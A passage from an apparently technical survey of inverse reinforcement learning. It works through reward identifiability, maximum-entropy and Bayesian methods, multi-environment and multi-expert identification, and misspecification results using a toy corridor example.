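For the corridor, take three features that mark whether the agent is in A, B or C. The demonstrator's walk from A has feature expectations of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Suppose the algorithm's first policy pushes against the wall at A forever, which gives feature expectations of 10, 0 and 0. Step 2 then returns weights of about −0.99 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.09 for C. The best policy for those weights is to go right, which matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops. If the first policy instead paces back and forth between A and B, the weights are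 −0.74, −0.66 and 0.14. The first reward is almost entirely a penalty on A, while the second penalises both A and B. The two runs differ only in the arbitrary policy chosen in step 1.

Abbeel and Ng guarantee their algorithm's performance but say that it may not recover the true reward. They prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and they give a number of demonstrations that is always sufficient. This number can be far higher than necessary. For the corridor, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it is about 287,000, when one demonstration would be enough. They also show that if the features miss part of the true reward, performance falls by an amount proportional to the largest error.

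When no single policy on the list matches the demonstrator, the algorithm can choose among several at random at the start of each run, so that their average matches hers. If the demonstrator is a driver who keeps a moderate distance from the car ahead, this could produce a machine that tailgates on half its trips and stays far back on the rest. The machine does as well as the driver if the reward really is linear in distance, but few passengers would consider them equally good.

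### Maximum entropy

Many different mixtures of behaviour can match the same feature counts. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one that is otherwise as random as possible. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the result as the most non-committal reward consistent with the demonstrations. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path τ is

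$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(w \cdot f(\tau)\big)}{Z(w)}$$

where $f(\tau)$ counts the features along the path and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer chooses the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The average log-likelihood of those paths is $w \cdot \bar f - \log Z(w)$, where $\bar f$ is the average feature count in the record. The derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is the average feature count that the model predicts, so the gradient is simply

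$$\nabla_w L = \bar f - \mathbb{E}_w[f]$$

A feature's weight goes up if the demonstrator's paths contain more of that feature than the model predicts, and down if they contain less.

Suppose the agent in the corridor makes some mistakes and takes three moves on average to get from A to C. Let the only feature be the number of moves. With a weight of −0.69 per move, the model predicts an average of six moves, because each long path is unlikely but there are many of them. The gradient is the observed average minus the predicted one, 3 − 6 = −3, so the weight falls. At −1.10 the model predicts an average of three moves, and the gradient is zero.

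If the agent always took the shortest path, which has two moves, no finite weight would fit. The model predicts an average of more than two moves at every finite weight, so the search would keep lowering the weight forever. Programs avoid this by stopping early or penalising weights far from zero, which is another selection rule.

If we add a second feature that counts entries into C, its gradient is always zero, because every complete path enters C exactly once and so the recorded and predicted counts are both 1. Its weight therefore stays at the starting value the programmer chose. If that value was 0, the learned reward will describe an agent that dislikes walking and doesn't care about C. Maximum entropy fixes the probability of each path, but several rewards can produce those probabilities, and here the starting weight determines which one the program returns.

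When outcomes are uncertain, including the transition probabilities in the formula is not enough, because it would still give extra probability to high-reward paths whose reward came from luck. It would overestimate how often a commuter's bicycle survives a ride, as if her wanting it to last reduced the wear. Kang notes that this model of paths differs from a model of a demonstrator who weighs each action's immediate reward and future value. The later *maximum causal entropy* version, the subject of Gleave and Toyer's tutorial, randomises only the demonstrator's choices and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged.

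### A prior over rewards

Instead of searching for one reward, an observer can spread her belief over many. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with the demonstrator's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

where $D$ is the record of behaviour, $P(R)$ is the observer's prior belief in the reward $R$, and $P(D \mid R)$ comes from a noisy model of the demonstrator.

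Suppose the observer gives each of the five corridor rewards a prior probability of 20% and assumes a Boltzmann agent with β = 1. She then sees flawless walks from A to C:

| Reward function | Prior | After 1 walk | After 10 walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal reward | 20% | 14% | 0.03% |
| Tenfold reward | 20% | 31% | 63% |
| Zero reward | 20% | 12% | Below 0.01% |
| Step cost | 20% | 29% | 37% |
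| Shaped reward | 20% | 14% | 0.03% |

The zero reward fits the demonstrations poorly because it predicts a 50/50 choice at every step, so ten flawless walks would require the agent to choose "right" twenty times in a row by chance. Unlike the margin rule, this comparison uses evidence from the demonstrations. But the evidence depends on the noise model, and the machine whose motor turns only one way would produce the same table.

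The goal reward fits worse than the tenfold one for a similar reason. With β fixed at 1, flawless behaviour is evidence that mistakes forfeit a lot of reward, so larger rewards fit better. A hundredfold reward would fit better still. Only a prior that makes large rewards improbable stops the estimate from growing.

The goal reward and the shaped reward remain equally likely however many walks the observer sees, because both give every record the same probability. If she had started out thinking the goal reward twenty times as likely as the shaped one, no number of walks would change that ratio. The choice between rewards that differ only by shaping therefore depends entirely on the prior. The prior is at least explicit, and the final distribution, unlike a single answer, shows how much uncertainty remains.

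The main practical obstacle is computation. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm explores the distribution by moving from one candidate reward to another, and must compute the best behaviour for each. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead moves through action values and calculates the rewards from them, which is much simpler. The paper reports that this method scales better than the older one and also works in continuous environments.

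### A reference action

Economists usually fix the payoff of one action in each state and measure everything else against it. Kang describes how this works in John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, where the reference action is replacing the engine. Its payoff, the cost of a new engine, is part of the model and not something to estimate. Kang also gives the proof, which he credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), that for a noisy demonstrator this is enough to determine the whole reward function. He proves it for the entropy model, but the same three steps work for the Boltzmann agent in the corridor. Let going left be the reference action, with a reward of 0:

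1. The agent's choice frequencies give the gaps between action values, 0.09 at A and 0.19 at B.
2. Going left from A brings no reward and leaves the agent at A, so its action value is 0.9 times the value of A. The value of A is 0.09 more than that, which is possible only if it equals 0.9. Going left from B leads to A and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the value of B is 0.81 + 0.19 = 1.
3. The reward for each move is its action value minus the discounted value of the next state. Going right gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 from A and 1 from B.

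This is exactly the goal reward. If the observer had instead chosen going right as the reference action, the same steps would give a reward of −0.09 for going left from A and −0.19 for going left from B. Under that reward function, the agent is only penalized for going left and gets no reward for reaching C.

Kang calls the reference payoff a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can explain. It can still change predictions about new options. If someone adds an exit at A with a reward of 0.5, walking on to C, for 0.9, is best under the first reward, but leaving is best under the second. The method is therefore most convincing where the reference payoff comes from outside the behavioural data, as the price of an engine does, and the corridor has no such payoff.

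Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the missing information instead. In *adversarial IRL*, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2017, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from an imitator's. Its score for each move has two parts, one meant to capture the reward and the other the shaping. Kang shows that when training succeeds perfectly, the total score equals the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes the action, which an observer could get by counting how often the demonstrator takes it. Separating the reward from the shaping requires four further conditions: the reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any condition fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

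### Keeping the set, or taking its centre

Some recent work keeps the whole feasible reward set for as long as possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes this set with linear constraints and fixes the scale by requiring that all rewards be non-negative and add up to 1. This excludes the zero reward, but in an environment that never ends it still allows a reward that is the same for every action in every state, which is just as uninformative.

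Kim and colleagues choose from the set by comparing the demonstrators with a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse. They pick a reward that makes the difference in return between the two as large as possible. If the demonstrations are for training a language model, the baseline can be the model before that training. A constant reward gives the demonstrators and the baseline the same return, so this method won't pick one if any reward in the set gives the demonstrators a higher return. Several rewards may still share the largest difference.

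Another option is to choose the average of the set, called the *reward centroid*. Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli (2025) derived a formula for it. A policy's return under the average reward equals its average return over all the rewards in the set, so the best policy for the centroid is a sensible compromise when the right reward is unknown.

The centroid of the feasible rewards depends on how the feasible set is defined. In the corridor, if rewards on states can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and all are equally likely, the centroid is about −0.57 at A, −0.18 at B and 0.06 at C. If rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, the centroid is positive in every cell, including A.

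In the entropy model, the rewards that fit a policy π are all shaped versions of $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where λ is the weight on entropy. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) instead choose the one with the smallest average squared reward, giving more weight to the states and actions that occur most often in the demonstrator's behaviour. Exactly one reward meets this condition, so they can prove how fast an estimate approaches it as the data grow. They stress that the rule selects a representative of the rewards that fit and does not remove the ambiguity.

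Suppose an agent in the corridor goes right three times out of four in both cells, and λ is 1. Because the corridor ends at C, visits are counted over one walk. The least-squares reward is then about −1.3 for going left from either cell, −0.3 for going right from A and 0.1 for entering C. The economists' rule, with going left as the reference action, gives 13.6 for entering C, yet both rewards predict the same behaviour.

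## Can more environments or more demonstrators narrow the choice?

Watching a demonstrator for longer in one environment improves an observer's estimates of how often she takes each action and where each action leads. Once the observer knows both exactly, more data adds nothing. Cao and colleagues count *nk* unknown rewards for *n* states and *k* actions. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a noisy demonstrator's policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, which leaves *n* unknowns. A second environment supplies another *n*(*k* − 1) numbers and, if the reward is the same, no new unknown rewards.

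Suppose a second agent in the corridor also goes right from A and B, but has a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. If both agents are optimal, this rules out the shaped reward, which pays 4.5 for moving from A to B, −4 for entering C and −5 for turning back. Under that reward, entering C from B is worth −4 to the second agent, but pacing between B and A forever is worth about −3.67, so it would turn back. The shaping cancelled out for the first agent only because 4.5 is 5 times its discount factor of 0.9. The goal reward, the tenfold reward, the step cost and the zero reward still fit both agents.

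### When the observer designs the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each environment as an experiment on an optimal agent whose rewards depend only on the state. They distinguish two sources of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity comes from changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour in any environment, such as rescaling, and from the constant reward, which fits any behaviour. *Experimental* ambiguity, the only kind that more experiments can remove, comes from rewards that imply the same behaviour in the environments tried so far but different behaviour in others.

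For example, an agent in a maze might take the shortest path to a square *x* from every starting point. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or another square *y* gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls can help distinguish these explanations. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4. This shows that *y* is also rewarding, and roughly how the two rewards compare.

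An observer who could set the transition probabilities freely could recover every reward, up to scale and an added constant, as follows:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay in its state or move to the partner state. Its choice shows which is better. Repeat with the winners until only the best state remains, and find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
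3. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the reward of the state in question is 1 − α.

Each experiment tests many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 100 states, about 20 experiments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also simulate an observer who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square has a reward of 10, five have 1, and the rest have 0. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and selection rule left an average error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square. They instead choose each new maze to guarantee the largest cut in the volume of rewards that still fit. They prove that this method needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible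 plan, and they report that it identified the rewards effectively.

### One person, many tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a machine that helps one person with a series of tasks. In each task, the person maximises a known task reward *R* plus an unknown intrinsic reward θ that never changes. If the task is parking a car, *R* might reward getting into the space, while θ covers concerns such as not boxing in the neighbours.

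They call two intrinsic rewards *behaviourally equivalent* if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment and with every task reward. They prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. Scale is no longer ambiguous, because the task reward provides a unit. On the corridor's wet floor, for example, a known penalty of 5 for entering C deters an agent with the goal reward but not one with the tenfold reward. This works only if the person values the task reward at exactly its stated size, and someone told that a parking space is worth 5 points may not care about points.

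If the machine can choose the tasks, it can give the person a choice in each state between staying there and moving to a reference state with reward 0. Varying the task reward then works as a binary search for the intrinsic reward of every state at once. If intrinsic rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each demonstration reveals the person's choice in every state, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate each reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

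The machine usually has to take tasks as they come. In that version, it proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The machine keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward still possible and acts on the reward at its centre. Each correction eliminates the rewards on one side of a cut through the centre, and the machine then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. With *d* unknown rewards, it makes at most

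$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes. For the corridor, with one state's reward fixed at 0 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 48. For an environment with 100 states, it is about 119,000. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to *d*.

The machine may never identify θ. If the same task keeps coming up, the machine learns nothing new, but it can avoid further mistakes by copying the first demonstration. The guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not their severity, so the machine could still make its most harmful mistake on a rare task late in the series.

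### Comparing environments as they are

Most observers have to work with environments they didn't design. Cao and colleagues ask when two are different enough, assuming that the demonstrators follow the entropy model and share a reward that depends only on the state and action. Let the environments have discount factors γ and γ̃ and transition probabilities *T* and *T̃*. Look for numbers *w*(*s*) and *w̃*(*s*) for each state such that

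$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

Each side is a shaping term with its sign reversed, so a solution describes a change to the reward that counts as shaping in both environments. Neither demonstrator's behaviour could reveal such a change. The pair is *value-distinguishing* if, in every solution, at least one of *w* and *w̃* is constant across states. The two policies then determine the shared reward up to an added constant.

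The corridor passes this test when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. The same algebra works for two Boltzmann agents with β = 1. If both have the goal reward, the patient agent's choices show gaps between action values of 0.09 at A and 0.19 at B, and the impatient agent's choices show gaps of 0.25 and 0.75. Each agent's gaps express the four rewards in terms of its own values for A and B. Equating the two sets of expressions gives four equations for four unknown values, and the only solution is the one that yields the goal reward. (Even the constant is settled here, because the corridor ends at C.) The reward for entering C, for example, is

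$$\frac{(0.75 - 0.25) - (0.19 - 0.09)}{0.9 - 0.5} = 1$$

The answer can be sensitive to errors when the denominator is small. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in one of the gaps would change the answer by 1, which is the whole reward. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies matter more when the equations are nearly redundant.

The corridor fails the test if both agents have a discount factor of 0.9 and their environments differ only in a slippery floor at A, where a move right succeeds half the time. A reward of −9 for entering C and −1 for every other move fits both agents exactly as well as the goal reward does. The slippery floor changes only the odds of ending up at A or B, so the agents' responses to it show how they value A relative to B, but not how they value either relative to C.

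Changing the dynamics also helps less if the reward may depend on the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping such a reward preserves behaviour under any transition probabilities. Adding more environments with the same discount factor therefore cannot reveal whether a reward has been shaped.

### Several experts, and transfer without identification

Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check in a large environment. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. For two experts and *n* states, they stack the transition matrices for all actions into one large matrix:

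$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

The *rank* of a matrix is its number of independent rows. The experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has the required rank. For the corridor, that rank is 5, counting C as a state that the agent never leaves, but the pair with the slippery floor at A reaches only 4. The test extends to any number of experts.

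For some environments, though, no number of experts is enough. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Suppose the cycling commuter gets an extra reward of 10 on every dry day, whatever she does. It raises the value of all her options equally, so it wouldn't change her choices, whichever bicycle or repair shop she had. An observer could watch her for years without learning whether she likes dry weather, but would need to know that to predict whether she would accept a job in a drier city.

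An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in one new environment may not need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the earlier experts gives an optimal policy there if and only if watching another expert in that environment would rule out no more rewards. They tested this in a 400-state grid where each state includes a wind direction the agent can't influence. After four experts, each with different wind patterns, further experts added no information. The reward learned from those four differed from the true one but still produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

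If the experts vary enough, an observer can check in advance whether the learned reward will transfer to a changed environment. This partly answers the earlier worry that demonstrations alone guarantee nothing about such an environment. The check requires the new environment's transition probabilities, and small errors in estimating them can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test that allows for a known margin of error, but it covers full identification of the reward, not transfer.

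### When no demonstrator is optimal

Different demonstrators can add information even within one environment if they fall short of the best behaviour in different ways. Kim and colleagues assume that each demonstrator has a declared limit ε on how much return she loses compared with an optimal policy. The observer keeps only the rewards under which no demonstrator exceeds her limit.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set if her ε is below the share of her time she spends on state-action pairs no earlier demonstrator tried, divided by the number of pairs already tried. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and she spends 20% of her time on others, the set is guaranteed to shrink when her ε is below 0.004, on a scale where all rewards add up to 1. The set can also shrink when this condition isn't met.

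The method can also recover the rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. Suppose a driver's declared limit is a loss of 0.3 compared with the best policy. Under a candidate reward, she loses 0.3 compared with the true optimal policy, which itself falls 0.1 short of another policy. Her loss compared with the best is then at least 0.4, which exceeds her limit, so the observer can discard the candidate. With enough demonstrators whose limits are nearly tight, every seriously wrong reward fails this way. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods keep a fixed error while their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

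The declared limits are the weak point, because someone must already know a good deal about the reward to say how much return a driver loses. A limit set too low can exclude the true reward, one set too high excludes almost nothing, and the constant reward satisfies every limit.

### Demonstrators who react to each other

In a game, a player's behaviour depends on the other players' policies as well as her own reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as a ranger and a poacher.

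Suppose the ranger patrols the north of a park half the time and the south half the time. One poacher gets a reward of 1 for hunting where the ranger is absent and −1 for hunting where she is present. His expected reward is 0 in both places, so he splits his time evenly between them. A second poacher, who doesn't care about rangers and likes both places equally, does the same. If the ranger moved permanently to the north, the first poacher would go south 88% of the time (for a Boltzmann policy with β = 1), and the second would still split his time evenly. As long as the ranger keeps to her even patrol, she can't tell which poacher she faces, however much data she collects.

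Bergerault and colleagues prove that this can lead the ranger to poor decisions as well as a poor estimate of the reward. In some games, no algorithm can guarantee the leader a better than even chance of ending up within a certain distance of her best policy if she uses a single fixed policy throughout, whichever one she picks. They propose that the leader vary her policy, choosing the variations that reveal most about the follower's reward. Her loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions, so halving it takes about four times as many. They also prove that no method can shrink it at a faster rate in the worst case.

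These results assume that the follower responds to each policy according to his real reward. A poacher who realised that the ranger was testing him might stay away from his favourite site until the tests were over.

### Applying this to people

An experimenter can rebuild a maze for a mouse, but many of the environments in these proofs would be impossible or cruel to impose on a person. Amin and Singh's procedure, for example, has the agent choose gambles that could leave it in the worst state forever. Researchers who study people mostly rely on changes that happen anyway, and the changes they need may not have occurred where a prediction matters most, as in Rawat and Rust's example of the Danish car tax.

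An observer also learns nothing about rewards in states the demonstrator can't reach, as Cao and colleagues point out. States she rarely reaches are nearly as difficult, because the identification theorems assume her choice probabilities are known in every state. To apply the theorems to a driver, an observer would need to see many of her choices in skids and near-collisions as well as in ordinary driving.

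Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person in a changing environment could replace several experts, as long as her reward stays fixed. If it changes, the method can return a reward that nobody has. Suppose the patient agent in the corridor has the goal reward, but the impatient one has the zero reward and goes left or right at random. An observer who assumes that they share a reward and solves the four equations gets −0.25 for entering C and −0.125 for every other move. This reward predicts both agents' choices perfectly, though neither has it. With only four equations for four unknowns, almost any two agents would appear to share a reward. A third action or a third environment would give more equations than unknowns, and the equations would then usually contradict each other if the agents' rewards differed.

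## What happens when the assumptions about the demonstrator are wrong?

An IRL program can fit a demonstrator's behaviour well even when its model of her is wrong, because it can adjust the reward function to make up for the error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both the reward and how she acts on it, so the program can't avoid wrong models by assuming nothing and inferring both.

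### A planner and a reward

They describe a person by a pair: a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) is the policy the observer sees. In the corridor, where the agent always goes right, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function |
| --- | --- |
| Rational: picks the best policy | +1 for entering C |
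| Anti-rational: picks the worst policy | −1 for entering C |
| Indifferent: goes right whatever the reward | Any reward at all |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for every move right, 0 for every move left |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for every move right, 0 for every move left |

An indifferent planner produces the same policy whatever reward function it is given, like a machine whose motor only turns one way. This is enough to prove the theorem that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function.

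Observing more environments doesn't solve this, because an anti-rational agent with the negated reward acts exactly like the rational agent in every environment, whatever the walls or discount factor.

Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator could lead to large losses. Suppose a machine must choose between two options for someone, each worth between −1 and 1 to her, and has no idea which she prefers. Whichever it picks, she could lose 2 compared with the other option. Tossing a coin limits her expected loss to 1, and no other method guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues that generalises this. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

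### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue as follows:

1. A program for any fitting pair needs only a few more lines to produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
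2. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to produce the indifferent pair or the greedy pair. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair into its anti-rational counterpart, so the right pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
4. A pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the policy, because it also has to specify which choices were mistakes and how bad they were.

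The paper proves steps 1 to 3, assuming the programming language can express those extra lines briefly. Step 4 is a conjecture, which the paper supports with evidence that judgements of rationality are intricate and variable. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to account for that difference. Other studies found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and that hearing an argument sometimes changed people's minds about which of two choices was rational.

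Step 4 would fail if the shortest program for someone's policy worked by applying a reasonable planner to a reasonable reward. Even then, the indifferent and greedy pairs would be about as simple as the reasonable one, so simplicity still wouldn't identify the right pair.

Pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit of program halves a pair's prior probability, a pair ten bits shorter is about 1,000 times as probable. But a gap of so few bits depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for finding the largest number would make the rational pair shorter, and one with a command for finding the smallest would make its opposite shorter.

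### Adding assumptions, or learning the biases

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people's inferences too, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and propose looking for a small set to build into machines. Standard IRL already makes a strong normative assumption, that the demonstrator is optimal or nearly optimal.

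Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two methods that make weaker assumptions about the demonstrator. Both assume that the demonstrator plans the same way on similar tasks, and both use a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy.

In one version, the observer knows the reward for some tasks. The researchers trained the network on 7,000 of these until it planned as the demonstrator did. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards for 1,000 other tasks until it reproduced her behaviour. In the other version, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The network started as an optimal planner, and training then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

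The demonstrators were simulated agents on grids of 14 by 14 squares. One was optimal, two discounted the future inconsistently, one planned only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version. The score was the reward a machine would collect by acting on the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum. Averages over the six demonstrators of each kind are:

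| Method | Without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learns the planner without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was the safer choice, since each fixed assumption did badly on one kind of demonstrator. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the harm from the network's approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, where exact planning scored 96% even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Exact planning did much worse with noise, but only in a version that assumed there was no noise, so the comparison is weak evidence about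 exact planning in general.

When the researchers removed the optimal starting point from the second version, the average score fell to 3%. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest such a low score, because nothing then favoured a rational planner over the alternatives.

The first version depends on someone knowing the rewards for 7,000 tasks. Those rewards are easy to get in a game with points, but nobody has a list of them for a person's career or friendships. Shah and colleagues also doubt that people have the same biases in every kind of task, because they may use different rules of thumb in each.

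### False beliefs and short-sighted plans

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe how IRL can go wrong when the observer misjudges what a person can do, what she knows or how far ahead she plans. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she likes walking.

Such errors are hard to detect, as the commuter example shows. Suppose she keeps riding a worn bicycle and never takes it to the shop, although her rewards haven't changed. She may believe the shop still employs the bad mechanic, or she may be thinking only about today, when a worn ride gives 1 and the bus gives 0. An observer who assumes she is optimal and well informed will conclude that a worn ride is worth at least 2 to her, because the shop would be the better choice if it were worth less.

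All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, but they call for different help. If she has a false belief, a machine should tell her about the new mechanic. If she is short-sighted, it should remind her about tomorrow. If she really enjoys riding a worn bicycle that much, it should leave her bicycle alone.

The model that predicts a person's behaviour most accurately can be wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys the task predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her real goal but wrongly predicts she will take two days off is correct on only 98%. Choosing by accuracy alone would favour the first model, which would predict that she carries on with the boring task even when a shortcut to the goal appears.

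A demonstrator's bias can help an observer infer her reward, if the observer knows about the bias. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan give an example in which a person can head for one of two rewards but might fall into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't show her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one she prefers. Skalse and Abate note that the same study found large errors when the model of the demonstrator was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved.

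### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which mistakes about the demonstrator are harmless. They assume unlimited data and use two standards of harmlessness. The weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine must choose between imperfect options.

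| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann | If she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
| Entropy | No simple condition | Only if nothing but the weight on entropy is wrong |

The Boltzmann model is fairly robust by the weaker standard. Suppose the agent in the corridor has the goal reward but gets distracted near the exit, so it goes right 90% of the time from A and 60% from B. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 still infers that right is the best move in both cells. But she also infers that a mistake at A loses more than five times as much reward as one at B, when it actually loses about half as much. A machine that relied on her estimates and could prevent mistakes in only one cell might therefore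 choose the wrong cell.

The usual models tolerate no error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities under either standard. In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount factor would probably still give a nearly correct reward, and they tested this in a later paper.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two reward functions are. They remove any difference due to shaping or redistribution, scale both rewards to length 1, and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that the Boltzmann and entropy models keep the inferred reward within a distance ε of the demonstrator's true reward if and only if she behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within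 ε of her own. They admit that this condition is hard to interpret, so they also study particular mistakes in the model of the demonstrator.

The observed policy may contain a small error. Suppose a Boltzmann agent in the corridor gets 0.01 for entering C, so it goes right from B 50.05% of the time. With −0.01, it would go right 49.75% of the time, so an error of 0.3 percentage points is enough to confuse a reward with its opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness. The corridor example depends on the agent being nearly indifferent to the outcome. If an agent's choices show clear preferences, a small error in their frequencies changes the inferred reward only slightly.

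They prove that however small the error in the discount factor, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, the point at which the two scaled rewards are 60 degrees apart. Suppose an optimal agent in the corridor has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.89. This reward fits everything she sees: 89 for moving from A to B, −99 for entering C, −100 for turning back at B, and 0 for running into the wall. It is the goal reward with a potential of 100 at B, which would be harmless if the discount factor really were 0.89. But with the true factor, walking from A to C is worth 89 − 0.9 × 99 = −0.1. Running into the wall is worth 0, so a machine that used this reward would push against the wall at A forever.

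Small errors in the transition probabilities can cause similar mistakes. Suppose the observer thinks that a sound bicycle is equally likely to survive a ride or wear out, when it actually wears out 51% of the time. The observer could infer a reward of 505 if it survives and −495 if it wears out, because these average 5 at even odds, which matches the commuter's real reward. At the true odds they average −5, so a machine using them would recommend always taking the bus.

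These rewards have to be extreme. If the observer in the corridor had assumed a discount factor of 0.899, the potential at B would have to exceed 900 before the machine stayed at A. A program biased toward small rewards would never return such a function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding troublesome rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but anyone who does this has to be sure that the true reward isn't one of them. They see the results as a serious challenge to using IRL to learn preferences, though not as proof that typical errors are large.

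### When preferences change with the date

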